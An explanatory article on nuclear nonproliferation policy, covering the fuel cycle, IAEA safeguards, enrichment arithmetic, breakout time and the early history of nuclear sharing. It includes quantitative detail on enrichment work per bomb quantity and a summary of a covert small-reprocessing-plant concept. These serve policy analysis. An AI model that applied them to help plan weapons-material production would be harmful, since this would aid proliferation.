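# Promoting nuclear power while restricting uranium enrichment and plutonium reprocessing

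## Reactors, bombs and the two technologies between them

Nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons both draw their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms in a chain reaction. Since the 1950s, the countries that mastered fission first have helped others build reactors for electricity, research and medicine. They have also tried, more strictly since the 1970s, to keep most of them from acquiring the technology to enrich uranium or reprocess spent reactor fuel. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium and uranium from spent fuel. Both have ordinary commercial uses, but both can also produce the explosive material for a bomb, which is the most difficult and expensive part of a weapons programme to obtain. Exporting governments call them the sensitive technologies.

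### From the mine to spent fuel

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element that differ in weight. About 99.3 percent is uranium-238 and only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235. Most reactors depend on uranium-235 to keep the chain reaction going because neutrons of any speed can split it, whereas only fast neutrons can split uranium-238.

A mill near the mine crushes the ore, leaches out the uranium with acid and ships it as a concentrate called yellowcake. A conversion plant turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, because enrichment plants process uranium as a gas. The enrichment plant, now usually a hall of fast-spinning centrifuges, splits the gas into a stream with more uranium-235 and a stream with less. For power reactors, the richer stream typically reaches 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, according to the University of Idaho's *Nuclear fuel cycle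 overview*. A fabrication plant then makes the enriched uranium into solid fuel, seals it in metal rods and bundles the rods into assemblies, which spend about three years in the reactor.

While uranium-235 splits and gives off heat, some of the uranium-238 around it absorbs neutrons and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. Nature contains only traces of plutonium, but a reactor with ordinary uranium fuel makes some whether or not its owner wants it. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), spent fuel is about 96 percent uranium, 1 percent plutonium and 3 percent waste. In the "open" fuel cycle, the owner stores this fuel and eventually buries it. In the "closed" cycle, a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and recovers the uranium and plutonium, and another plant mixes the plutonium with uranium to make new fuel, called mixed oxide or MOX. The United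 States currently does no reprocessing.

Bomb material can leave this chain at two points, enrichment and reprocessing. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make weapons-grade uranium, which is about 90 percent uranium-235. A reprocessing plant separates plutonium from the intensely radioactive waste that made it hard to handle. Uranium from mines, mills and conversion plants can't be used in a bomb unless it is enriched, or irradiated in a reactor and then reprocessed for its plutonium. However, a country that imports highly enriched fuel or MOX already holds material usable in a bomb, even if it has no enrichment or reprocessing plant, which affects which fuels suppliers can safely ship.

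Power reactors produce electricity or heat. Research reactors are used for experiments, training and making radioactive isotopes, and their operators usually discard the heat. Although they are small, research reactors have played a large part in the history of proliferation, partly because some use more highly enriched fuel. Some research and power reactors run on natural uranium and use heavy water or graphite to slow the neutrons. A country with such a reactor and a reprocessing plant can obtain plutonium without enriching uranium.

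The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) separates low-enriched from highly enriched uranium at 20 percent uranium-235. This is a legal and inspection convention, not a physical threshold at which uranium becomes explosive. Weapons designers prefer about 90 percent, but the Arms Control Association (2026) points out that a bomb can work with less, and that most of the enrichment effort needed to reach 90 percent is already complete at 20. The IAEA also assigns each material a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that one bomb could be made, and estimates how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal components.

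| Material | Civilian use | Significant quantity | Time to metal bomb components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7% uranium-235) | Feed for enrichment; fuel for some reactors | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | Fuel for most power reactors | Amount containing 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | Fuel for some research reactors | Amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from oxide |
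| Plutonium in spent fuel | None until separated | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Separated plutonium | MOX fuel | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from oxide |

These times are planning figures, not forecasts. They assume that the state has already built and tested every plant it needs, including the enrichment or reprocessing plant, and has the non-nuclear parts of the bomb ready. A country with only a power reactor would need much longer to build a weapon than the table suggests.

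### The strategy

The strategy relies on the fact that a country can run reactors for decades without enriching or reprocessing, provided that somebody sells it fuel. Supplier governments sell or share reactors on condition that the recipient accepts inspection. They or their companies also supply the fuel, sometimes for the life of the reactor, so that the customer has less reason to make its own. They discourage other countries from acquiring enrichment and reprocessing technology by withholding equipment, attaching conditions to cooperation and applying diplomatic pressure. The states that already enrich or reprocess have mostly continued to do so, an inequality that critics of the arrangement have never accepted.

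The law supports this strategy only in part. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to safeguards on their civilian nuclear material. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, though they promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty does not ban enrichment or reprocessing for peaceful purposes, so suppliers who want a customer to forgo them have to refuse to provide the technology or bargain for the customer's agreement.

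### What inspectors may see

The IAEA was founded in 1957. Its statute directs it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not further any military purpose. It pursues the second aim through safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections.

Ordinary safeguards, which operate under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, work much like an audit. The state declares its nuclear material. Plant operators divide their facilities into accounting areas, record what enters and leaves each one, and periodically take stock. If they find less than the books show, the difference is called "material unaccounted for", and inspectors check whether measurement errors can explain it. Inspectors also take their own measurements, install seals and cameras, and collect environmental samples. They aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity early, and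 the conversion times in the table help determine how often they need to look.

Inspectors can audit nuclear material more reliably at reactors than at enrichment and reprocessing plants. At most reactors the material consists of fuel assemblies, which an inspector can count and identify. Enrichment and reprocessing plants handle gas, powder or liquid, some of which clings to pipes and filters where nobody can measure it well. A state can also hide centrifuges in a small building or underground. The difficulty of inspection is one reason suppliers restrict enrichment and reprocessing technology more tightly than reactors, even though reactors make plutonium.

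Under ordinary safeguards, inspectors on routine visits have access only to "strategic points" agreed beforehand. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week elsewhere, although the agency may make some visits unannounced. States outside the NPT can accept safeguards on particular items, such as one imported reactor, and leave the rest of their programme uninspected. Safeguards deter states from taking material by creating a risk of early detection, but they can't physically prevent it. Governments decide how to respond to anything detected.

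The larger weakness, which became plain in the early 1990s, was that inspectors could miss nuclear activity a state did not declare. Iraq had accepted inspection of its declared facilities while trying to enrich uranium elsewhere. North Korea had separated plutonium that it did not declare. The agency's mandate already covered undeclared material in principle, and the agency could ask for a special inspection if a state's explanations were inadequate. But its inspectors had little information about where to look and no easy way to get access.

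In 1997 the agency's board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, a supplement that a state signs on top of its safeguards agreement. It widens the inspectors' reach in three respects:

- **Sites without nuclear material.** Inspectors can visit places that support a nuclear programme but hold no accountable material, such as centrifuge workshops, research laboratories and uranium mines. The state must also report on its fuel-cycle research and on relevant trade.
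- **Short notice.** Inspectors need give only 24 hours' notice in most cases. If they are already at a site for another inspection, they can ask to see any other building there within two hours.
- **Follow-up of undeclared activity.** If a state's declarations contain gaps or contradictions, inspectors can go to the location concerned and take environmental samples.

The protocol gives the agency much less than a right to search anywhere. The agency may not check a state's declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and the state can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a bomb. If a state cannot admit inspectors to a location, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their questions by other means.

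The Additional Protocol is also voluntary. The Arms Control Association says 144 states have ratified it, plus Euratom, the European Union's nuclear body. Whether a country has ratified it affects what the IAEA will conclude about that country. According to Hiroshima for Peace's figures from the early 2020s, the IAEA found that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 72 countries, and it was still evaluating possible undeclared activity in another 60. For 45 countries with ordinary safeguards and no Additional Protocol, it concluded only that the *declared* material had remained in peaceful use. This is a much weaker finding because a secret programme would be undeclared.

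### Turning points, 1946–2026

- **1946:** The United States proposes international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union opposes the plan.
- **1953:** President Eisenhower offers to share civilian nuclear technology in his "Atoms for Peace" speech.
- **1970:** The NPT enters into force.
- **1974:** India explodes a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied.
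- **1978:** Exporting states, now organised as the 48-member Nuclear Suppliers Group, publish common guidelines for nuclear sales.
- **1997:** The IAEA's board approves the model Additional Protocol.
- **2009:** The United Arab Emirates renounces enrichment and reprocessing in an agreement with the United States.
- **2026:** The United States and Saudi Arabia sign an agreement with a possible path to Saudi enrichment, due to take effect after 14 December unless Congress blocks it, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026).

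### Three tests of success

Whether the separation between civilian and military technology held over these eighty years depends on the definition of "held". At least three definitions are in use, and the same country can meet one but not another.

The narrowest test is whether any state has diverted civilian facilities or their material to make a bomb. India's 1974 explosion is a failure on this test. Iraq's secret enrichment programme is harder to classify, because it ran beside the inspected facilities and involved no obvious diversion from them. Arguably, the separation held in Iraq, but Iraq came close to making it irrelevant. The test also leaves open how much indirect help to count. In several countries, scientists who had trained abroad under civilian programmes later worked on weapons, so an analyst who counts expertise as well as plutonium will find more failures. Where a state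 has no bomb, the controls may deserve little of the credit, because an ally may have protected it or it may never have wanted one.

A spread test is stricter, requiring that the sensitive technologies themselves stay with the countries that already have them. Japan passes the diversion test but fails this one, because it has built no bomb but has developed reprocessing for its power programme, with American consent. Specialists call this nuclear latency, meaning that a country has enrichment or reprocessing capability but no weapon. The argument for counting even a lawful, inspected plant as a failure is that intentions can change faster than plants can be built, and that a state can leave the treaty, as North Korea announced in 2003. A country that leaves with an enrichment plant already running is much closer to a bomb than one that has only ever bought its fuel.

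A government could satisfy both tests by selling no reactors, so a benefit test is also needed, under which the restrictions should not cause a large loss of the civilian value of nuclear energy. People mostly disagree about what that value includes. If it is electricity, a country that buys its fuel loses little as long as the supply is reliable. If it also includes independence from foreign suppliers, or an export business, then the country loses something even when every reactor runs at full power. Saudi Arabia's energy minister took this wider view in 2023, when he said that the kingdom intended to produce low-enriched uranium and nuclear fuel for its own use and for export.

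## How enrichment and reprocessing lead to bomb material

All three tests depend on enrichment and reprocessing being the right places to draw the line between civilian and military technology. The case for this is mostly about quantities. An enrichment plant just large enough to fuel one big power reactor could instead make material for more than 20 bombs a year. The reactor itself makes enough plutonium for about 30 a year, but its owner can't use any of it without a reprocessing plant.

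### Measuring enrichment

The isotopes of uranium behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants usually separate them by their small difference in weight. Because a single machine shifts the proportions only slightly, engineers link many machines into a cascade, in which each stage passes slightly richer gas up the line and slightly poorer gas back down. Natural uranium enters as feed, enriched product leaves at one end, and depleted waste, called tails, leaves at the other.

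Let F, P and W stand for the mass of uranium in the feed, product and tails, and let x stand for the share of uranium-235 in each. Whatever goes in must come out, which gives two equations:

F = P + W

F·x(F) = P·x(P) + W·x(W)

MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), a set of course notes, combines them to give the feed needed for each kilogram of product:

F/P = (x(P) − x(W)) / (x(F) − x(W))

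These equations determine how much uranium the plant needs, but not how hard the plant has to work. For that the industry uses the separative work unit, or SWU. The physicist Paul Dirac developed the underlying idea in 1941. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* explains, a fair measure of a machine should not depend on the mixture that happens to be inside it. Dirac's solution was to give each kilogram of uranium a "value" that depends only on its composition:

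V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. Separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

S = P·V(x(P)) + W·V(x(W)) − F·V(x(F))

Separative work has units of kilograms, and one kilogram is one separative work unit (SWU). In an ideal cascade, separative work is proportional to the total flow of gas, and therefore to the energy and capital that enrichment requires.

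Suppose that a large reactor takes 20 tonnes of fresh fuel a year at 4.5 percent uranium-235. The plant starts with natural uranium at 0.711 percent and leaves 0.3 percent in the tails. Each kilogram of product then needs 0.042/0.00411, or 10.22 kilograms, of feed, and leaves 9.22 kilograms of tails. The values are 2.780 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the work per kilogram of product is

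2.780 + (9.22 × 5.771) − (10.22 × 4.869) ≈ 6.23 SWU

The whole reload takes about 125,000 SWU and 204 tonnes of natural uranium.

Weapons-grade uranium takes far more work per kilogram, 192.9 SWU on the same assumptions, but a bomb needs few kilograms. The IAEA's significant quantity, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, is contained in 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Making that much takes about 5,400 SWU and 6 tonnes of natural uranium, so 125,000 SWU a year is enough for about 23 significant quantities a year.

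The figure of 23 assumes that the owner stops making reactor fuel, rearranges the cascades without losing time or material, and runs them at full capacity all year. It depends very little on how much uranium-235 is left in the tails. If the tails contain 0.2 percent instead of 0.3, the reload takes about 154,000 SWU and the bomb material about 6,300, so the ratio is 24.

The number of actual bombs is less certain. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against treating a significant quantity as the minimum needed for a weapon. For plutonium, the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms, while the IAEA uses 8. If the IAEA halved its figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its members would have to pay for the extra inspections.

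### Caps and stockpile limits

Most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If a plant kept all 7, it would have to remove about 840 of the other atoms to reach 4.5 percent uranium-235, about 120 more to reach 20 percent, and fewer than 30 more to reach 90 percent.

The table shows the separative work, calculated with the SWU formula, needed to produce one significant quantity of 90 percent enriched uranium from different starting stocks. The last column uses an estimate from Goldston's *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026) that a cascade of 175 Iranian IR-6 centrifuges does 912 SWU a year.

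| Starting stock | Uranium needed | Uranium-235 left in tails | Work still to do | Share of work already done | Time with one cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.711%) | 6,060 kg | 0.3% | 5,360 SWU | none | 5.9 years |
| 4.5% | 655 kg | 0.711% | 1,280 SWU | 76% | 17 months |
| 20% | 153 kg | 4.5% | 270 SWU | 95% | 3.5 months |
| 60% | 49 kg | 20% | 62 SWU | 99% | 25 days |

The shares depend somewhat on how much uranium-235 is left in the tails. In the 20 percent row, the operator saves effort by stopping when the tails still contain 4.5 percent uranium-235, and keeps them for later use. An operator with less uranium to spare could strip the tails down to the natural level. The remaining work would then be about 430 SWU, and 92 percent of the total would already be done.

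A cap on enrichment therefore lengthens the time needed to make bomb material, even if the cap is well below 90 percent. According to the Arms Control Association, the US-Saudi agreement of 2026 would limit any plant using American technology to 5 percent, with a possible increase to 20 percent after a further joint study. Starting from 5 percent, Saudi Arabia would still need about 1,200 SWU for each significant quantity, compared with between 270 and 430 SWU starting from 20 percent.

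A cap on enrichment level does little by itself if the owner can accumulate any amount of uranium below it. Several tonnes of reactor-grade uranium contain enough uranium-235 for several bombs, and three-quarters of the enrichment work is already done. A stockpile limit addresses this. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed it 202 kilograms of uranium at 3.67 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program*. That amount contains 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity, so Iran would have had to bring in and enrich several more tonnes of natural uranium to make a bomb.

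Stockpiles also affect how easily a state could hide the final stage. According to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, a secret site can be smaller if it starts with highly enriched material. In its table, a site starting from 60 percent enriched uranium needs roughly one-eightieth of the capacity required to meet the same deadline from natural uranium.

### Breakout time

Negotiators combined these quantities into a single number, breakout time. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) defines it as the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. The simplest estimate is the SWU still needed divided by the plant's annual SWU capacity.

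The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years. Besides limiting Iran's stock and enrichment level, it allowed Iran to enrich with only 5,060 of its first-generation centrifuges. Producing the permitted stock would take about 940 of the 5,400 SWU needed. That many centrifuges would take a year to do the remaining 4,400 or so if each did just under 0.9 SWU a year. Goldston's figures imply about 5.2 SWU a year for each IR-6, so limiting the number of centrifuges without limiting their type would have achieved much less.

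The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the breakout time at "probably less than one week". The table's figures make this plausible, since four IR-6 cascades starting from 60 percent would take about six days. Just before the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which Goldston calculates would yield material for nine weapons.

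Breakout time can overstate or understate how close a country is to a bomb. The calculation assumes perfect performance, as the Washington Institute notes, but real centrifuge plants break down. It also leaves out the work of turning the material into a weapon. When the 2015 talks ended, US intelligence thought this work would take Iran about a year, although Iran could do it while still enriching.

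The estimate also covered only declared plants, even though the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. The Congressional Research Service therefore describes it as an incomplete measure of what Iran could do. The estimate was useful for bargaining because both sides could see how it would change with the number of centrifuges or the size of a stockpile.

### Why centrifuges made the line harder to police

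The SWU formula is the same for every enrichment method, but plant size and power consumption differ between methods. The United States built its first large enrichment industry on gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through slightly more often. Each barrier enriches the gas only a little, so the gas has to pass through a very long series of them, with a compressor at every stage.

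A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride in a tall rotor at very high speed. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, and the machine draws off the enriched and depleted gas separately. Each centrifuge separates the isotopes more than a diffusion stage does but handles little gas, so operators need many of them in parallel.

Enriching uranium by diffusion takes about fifty times as much electricity as enriching it with centrifuges. *Separative Work Units (SWUs)*, an article in the online encyclopedia Citizendium, gives 2,400 to 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU for diffusion and about 50 for centrifuges. At those rates, the 125,000 SWU for a yearly reload would take about 35 megawatts of continuous power in a diffusion plant and 0.7 megawatts in a centrifuge plant. Producing the material for one bomb a year from natural uranium would take about 1.5 megawatts by diffusion but only about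 31 kilowatts with centrifuges, which is too small a load to stand out on a power grid.

Centrifuges also come in small units. About 1,030 IR-6 centrifuges could do the 5,400 SWU in a year, and a state could divide them among several buildings. Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard (2004), in *A Fresh Examination of the Proliferation Dangers of Light Water Reactors*, describe a large centrifuge plant as, in effect, many small plants side by side. Its owner can rearrange the units to change the enrichment level or move some elsewhere, which a diffusion plant does not allow. They add that a declared plant can mask a secret one, because analysts would already expect to see specialised equipment and traces of uranium in the country.

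When diffusion was the main enrichment method, governments could reasonably expect to notice a new plant from its size, power lines and waste heat. They could be much less sure of this once centrifuges spread beyond the suppliers' control. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in June 2025, or whether it held nuclear material, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors had been due to visit the plant on the day the Israeli strikes began.

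### Plutonium in spent fuel

Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons. Gilinsky and colleagues estimate that a 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor makes about 250 kilograms of plutonium a year, about 31 times the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms. By quantity alone, the reactor is at least as worrying as the enrichment plant that fuels it.

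But to extract the plutonium, the reactor's owner would have to process the radioactive spent fuel by remote control behind heavy shielding. An assembly from the most common type of light-water reactor contains roughly 5 kilograms of plutonium, so a significant quantity would require two assemblies, which are large objects that inspectors can count.

Plutonium and uranium are different elements, so they can be separated chemically, without a cascade. This means that reprocessing has no equivalent of the 5 percent cap on enrichment. Once separated, plutonium can be made into bomb components within weeks. Suppliers can limit an enrichment programme's enrichment level, stockpile and number of machines, but with reprocessing they mostly have to decide whether a country should have the plant at all.

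American policy on surplus warheads shows how well protected officials considered the plutonium in spent fuel. In the 1990s the US Department of Energy planned to make surplus weapons plutonium as inaccessible as the plutonium in ordinary commercial spent fuel. Harvard University's Belfer Center calls this goal the "spent fuel standard". The protection fades as spent fuel ages, because its radioactivity declines and it becomes easier to move.

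### Whether reactor plutonium works in a bomb

Defenders of commercial reprocessing long argued against restricting it on the grounds that plutonium from power reactors was useless for weapons. Weapons designers want plutonium-239, but the longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium turns into heavier isotopes. Specialists call the mixture in ordinary commercial spent fuel reactor-grade plutonium. Sigvard Eklund, then head of the IAEA, told Gilinsky in 1976 that reactor-grade plutonium could not be used in bombs. That year the US weapons laboratories gave international briefings to correct this belief, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group.

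The fullest official statement is the US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997). It concludes that a state could make a weapon from virtually any mixture of plutonium isotopes, though some mixtures are less convenient, mainly because they make the weapon harder to design, make and handle. The IAEA similarly applies the 8-kilogram figure in its accounting to both reactor-grade and weapons-grade plutonium.

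Some specialists think these warnings overstate the danger. In *Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, DeVolpi argues that campaigners quoted selectively from a former Los Alamos weapons theorist and that circumstantial evidence points to serious difficulties, though he accepts that public information can't settle the question. According to the US Department of Energy, the United States considered spending billions of dollars in the 1980s on a plant to turn reactor-grade plutonium into weapons-grade. This supports his view, since a government would hardly consider such a plant if the two were equally good. But the United States was choosing material for a large, modern arsenal, and a state that wanted its first few bombs might accept worse material.

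Gilinsky and colleagues consider much of this argument irrelevant, because a reactor's owner could remove part of the fuel after one operating cycle instead of three, and the plutonium in that fuel would be close to weapons-grade. However, a light-water reactor has to shut down for fuel removal, so an unusually early refuelling would attract attention.

If reactor-grade plutonium can be used in weapons, the case for restricting reprocessing is stronger, because a country that holds separated plutonium for fuel can't dismiss concern by arguing that the plutonium's isotopes make it unsuitable for bombs. This wouldn't make plutonium still in spent fuel any easier to extract.

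### Reactor fuel as a shortcut for a secret plant

Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard argue that a country with a small secret enrichment or reprocessing plant could use a light-water reactor's fuel, fresh or spent, to reach a bomb much sooner. They argue that policymakers overlooked this risk when they came to believe, by 2004, that light-water reactors were safe in almost any country without a commercial enrichment or reprocessing plant.

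Fresh fuel is low-enriched uranium, so most of the enrichment work needed for bomb material has already been done. The state would need to convert the fuel back into gas, but could skip mining, milling and the other early steps. Gilinsky and colleagues calculate that the secret enrichment plant could then be one-fifth the size of one fed with natural uranium. The SWU formula gives almost exactly this result for fuel enriched to 4.5 percent if the operator leaves about 1.2 percent uranium-235 in the tails. One significant quantity would then take about 1,070 SWU and 750 kilograms of fuel, so a 20-tonne reload would be enough for more than 25 significant quantities.

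For spent fuel, the three rely heavily on an informal 1977 design from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American centre of reprocessing research. The laboratory's engineers thought a small, crude reprocessing plant could be ready in four to six months, deliver its first 10 kilograms of plutonium about a week after starting, and then produce about 5 kilograms a day. Inspectors could easily miss the plant until fuel disappeared from the reactor's storage pool. By the time governments agreed on a response, the state might have enough material for several bombs.

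The US General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reviewed the design in 1978. It questioned how quickly a state could build the plant and how well the state could hide it, but found the idea credible for an experienced team. Gilinsky and colleagues caution that the plant existed only on paper and that reprocessing takes considerable know-how. They cite North Korea as a country with modest technology that had managed it, but acknowledge that fuel from a power reactor is harder to process than the plutonium production reactor fuel North Korea used.

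Defenders of the line can point to advantages that Gilinsky and colleagues concede. For its size, a light-water reactor makes less plutonium than a reactor running on natural uranium, and its fuel comes out more radioactive. Inspectors can follow the fuel more easily because the reactor must shut down to refuel. A customer that misuses its reactor risks losing its fuel supply. The reactor is a shortcut to bomb material only for a state that can already enrich or reprocess in secret, which is a reason to restrict both technologies.

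These replies depend on inspectors detecting missing fuel soon enough for governments to act. In his preface to the 2004 study, Henry Sokolski, who heads the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, complained that the IAEA reviewed its camera recordings of Iranian fuel only every 90 days. The center notes that the agency can accept longer detection times in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared activity. A country that hid a plant well could therefore face fewer checks on the fuel that would supply it.

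Iran's Bushehr power station is now the main case in dispute. It runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 percent and stores 210 tonnes of spent fuel. Sokolski, in *Missing from US-Iran talks* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), estimates that the spent fuel contains enough plutonium for more than 200 bombs and calls for more inspections and regular removal of the fuel. Karimi, in *Beyond alarmism* (2026), replies that plutonium in spent fuel under IAEA safeguards does not give Iran a practical ability to build a weapon.

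Bushehr is the only Iranian nuclear facility that the IAEA has inspected since June 2025, most recently in September 2026, the Los Angeles Times reports. This supports Karimi on the present risk, since inspectors can still check the spent fuel at Bushehr but have lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium. It doesn't answer Sokolski's worry about what happens if Iran expels the inspectors. Removing the spent fuel would answer that worry, and Russia and Iran have an agreement to send it back to Russia, but the environmental group Bellona says it has been piling up at the plant for years.

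## The offer of reactors, from Atoms for Peace to Article IV

Under the first American plan for sharing atomic energy, in 1946, an international body would have owned every plant that could supply material for a bomb, including the reactors that make plutonium. Iran probably could not have owned a reactor like Bushehr under that plan. Within ten years the United States had given up on international ownership, was offering reactors to individual governments and had published the chemistry of reprocessing.

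### "Safe" and "dangerous" work

In January 1946 James Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, set up a committee on the international control of atomic energy. Its report is named after Byrnes's deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Consultants under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer prepared the plan, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). A simple ban on nuclear technology had little appeal because it would also have meant giving up its benefits.

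The consultants divided nuclear work into safe and dangerous activities. In the chapter reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they call an activity safe if, even with little supervision and whatever its operators intend, it is "physically incapable of contributing to the making of atomic weapons". They call it dangerous if it helps solve one of three problems: obtaining the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and making the weapon itself. A plant counts as dangerous even if it would need "subtle alterations" before it could help.

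| Activity | Consultants' plan, 1946 | What happened from the 1950s |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and research | Open to everyone | Open to everyone |
| Small research reactors | Open to nations, with specially treated fuel | Suppliers exported them, some with highly enriched fuel |
| Power reactors that make no new bomb material | Open to nations, with some supervision | Never became the standard design |
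| Reactors that make plutonium | International ownership | National or private ownership; widely exported |
| Uranium mining | International ownership | National or private ownership |
| Enrichment | International ownership | National ownership; mostly secret at first |
| Reprocessing | International ownership | National ownership; chemistry published in 1955 |

Most of today's power reactors would count as dangerous by the 1946 standard, because they make plutonium. Another chapter of the report, also in Atomic Archive, describes plutonium-producing reactors as perhaps the most dangerous operations of all. The later strategy permitted reactors and relied on restricting reprocessing to keep their plutonium from being used in weapons.

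The consultants had considered letting nations run dangerous plants under inspection, which is roughly how IAEA safeguards now work. They rejected the idea because they expected it to cause friction and suspicion and to encourage deceit. They thought the chances of safeguarding the future were "hopeless" if nations ran the dangerous plants themselves. Under international ownership, inspectors would not have to judge intentions, because any national enrichment plant would break the rules whatever its stated purpose.

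The consultants calculated that for every kilowatt from a safe power reactor, the dangerous reactors that made its fuel would generate about one more. The international body would therefore have owned roughly half of any large nuclear power industry, leaving the rest to national industries. The consultants also expected the line between safe and dangerous work to need constant revision as the technology changed.

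### Denatured fuel

The safe reactors depended on "denatured" fuel, in which the explosive isotope is mixed with another isotope of the same element that chemical methods cannot separate from it. Uranium-238 is the natural choice for mixing with uranium-235, and plutonium-240 for mixing with plutonium-239. Separating them would require an isotope-separation plant like the wartime ones at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, though smaller. The consultants estimated that a state that seized the fuel of one power reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons from it.

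Press discussion of the plan soon made denaturing sound safer than the consultants had claimed. To correct this, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, called together twelve of its scientists, including Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe and Glenn Seaborg. In a statement published in the U.S. Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), they estimated that building a separation plant and processing enough denatured material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years. They warned that nobody should count on even one year if a state might already have such a plant. They added that some denatured materials could still be used to make a weapon, though a much less effective one.

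The distinction between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium fuel still relies on the idea of denaturing. It protects less well than the scientists expected, because a state that already has centrifuges can reverse the denaturing much faster than one that must first build an enrichment complex like Oak Ridge. For plutonium the idea has largely failed, given the US Department of Energy's conclusion that reactor-grade plutonium can be used in weapons.

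### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented a revised version of the plan. He added penalties for violators that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only in the last stage, once the control system worked. Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then negotiate controls.

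Each plan's order of steps put most of the early risk on the other side. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its bomb programme while the United States still had a nuclear monopoly. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed before anybody could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The talks had failed by the end of the year.

A better sequence would probably not have saved them. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" because the two governments wanted different things, had conflicting interests around the world and had distrusted each other increasingly since early 1945. They find that by mid-1946 the US administration had also given up whatever hope it had in the scheme. Carl Robichaud, in the magazine Asterisk, cites Gromyko's later judgement that Stalin would never have given up his bomb, because he understood that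 Truman would not give up his. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that historians have had much less Soviet than American material, so the Soviet side of this explanation is less certain. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952.

### Eisenhower's offer

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred the United States government from sharing even industrial nuclear knowledge with other countries, including Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. The Soviet and British nuclear tests showed that secrecy could not preserve the American monopoly. Both countries would soon have reactors to sell or give away, perhaps on easier terms.

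On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that governments with nuclear material contribute some of it to an international agency, which would store it and distribute it for medicine, agriculture and electricity. He hoped that these contributions would also leave less material for weapons. The speech was partly propaganda, since his administration wanted to calm public fear of atomic war while it built up the US arsenal, which grew from about 1,000 weapons to about 20,000 during his presidency.

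Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, objected to Eisenhower's proposal in 1954, telling his American counterpart, John Foster Dulles, that power reactors would themselves spread bomb material around the world. The consultants of 1946 had made the same point and proposed international ownership, but Eisenhower's plan had no equivalent. The IAEA opened in 1957 with the legal power to act as a bank for nuclear material, but governments gave it little to distribute and mostly dealt with each other directly.

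Congress made those direct deals possible with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The act let private American companies own reactors and let the government cooperate with other countries under formal agreements, still called 123 agreements after the section that covers them. Each partner had to guarantee that it would not use what it received for atomic weapons, research on them or any other military purpose. Turkey signed the first agreement in 1955, and more than twenty other countries followed by the end of that year.

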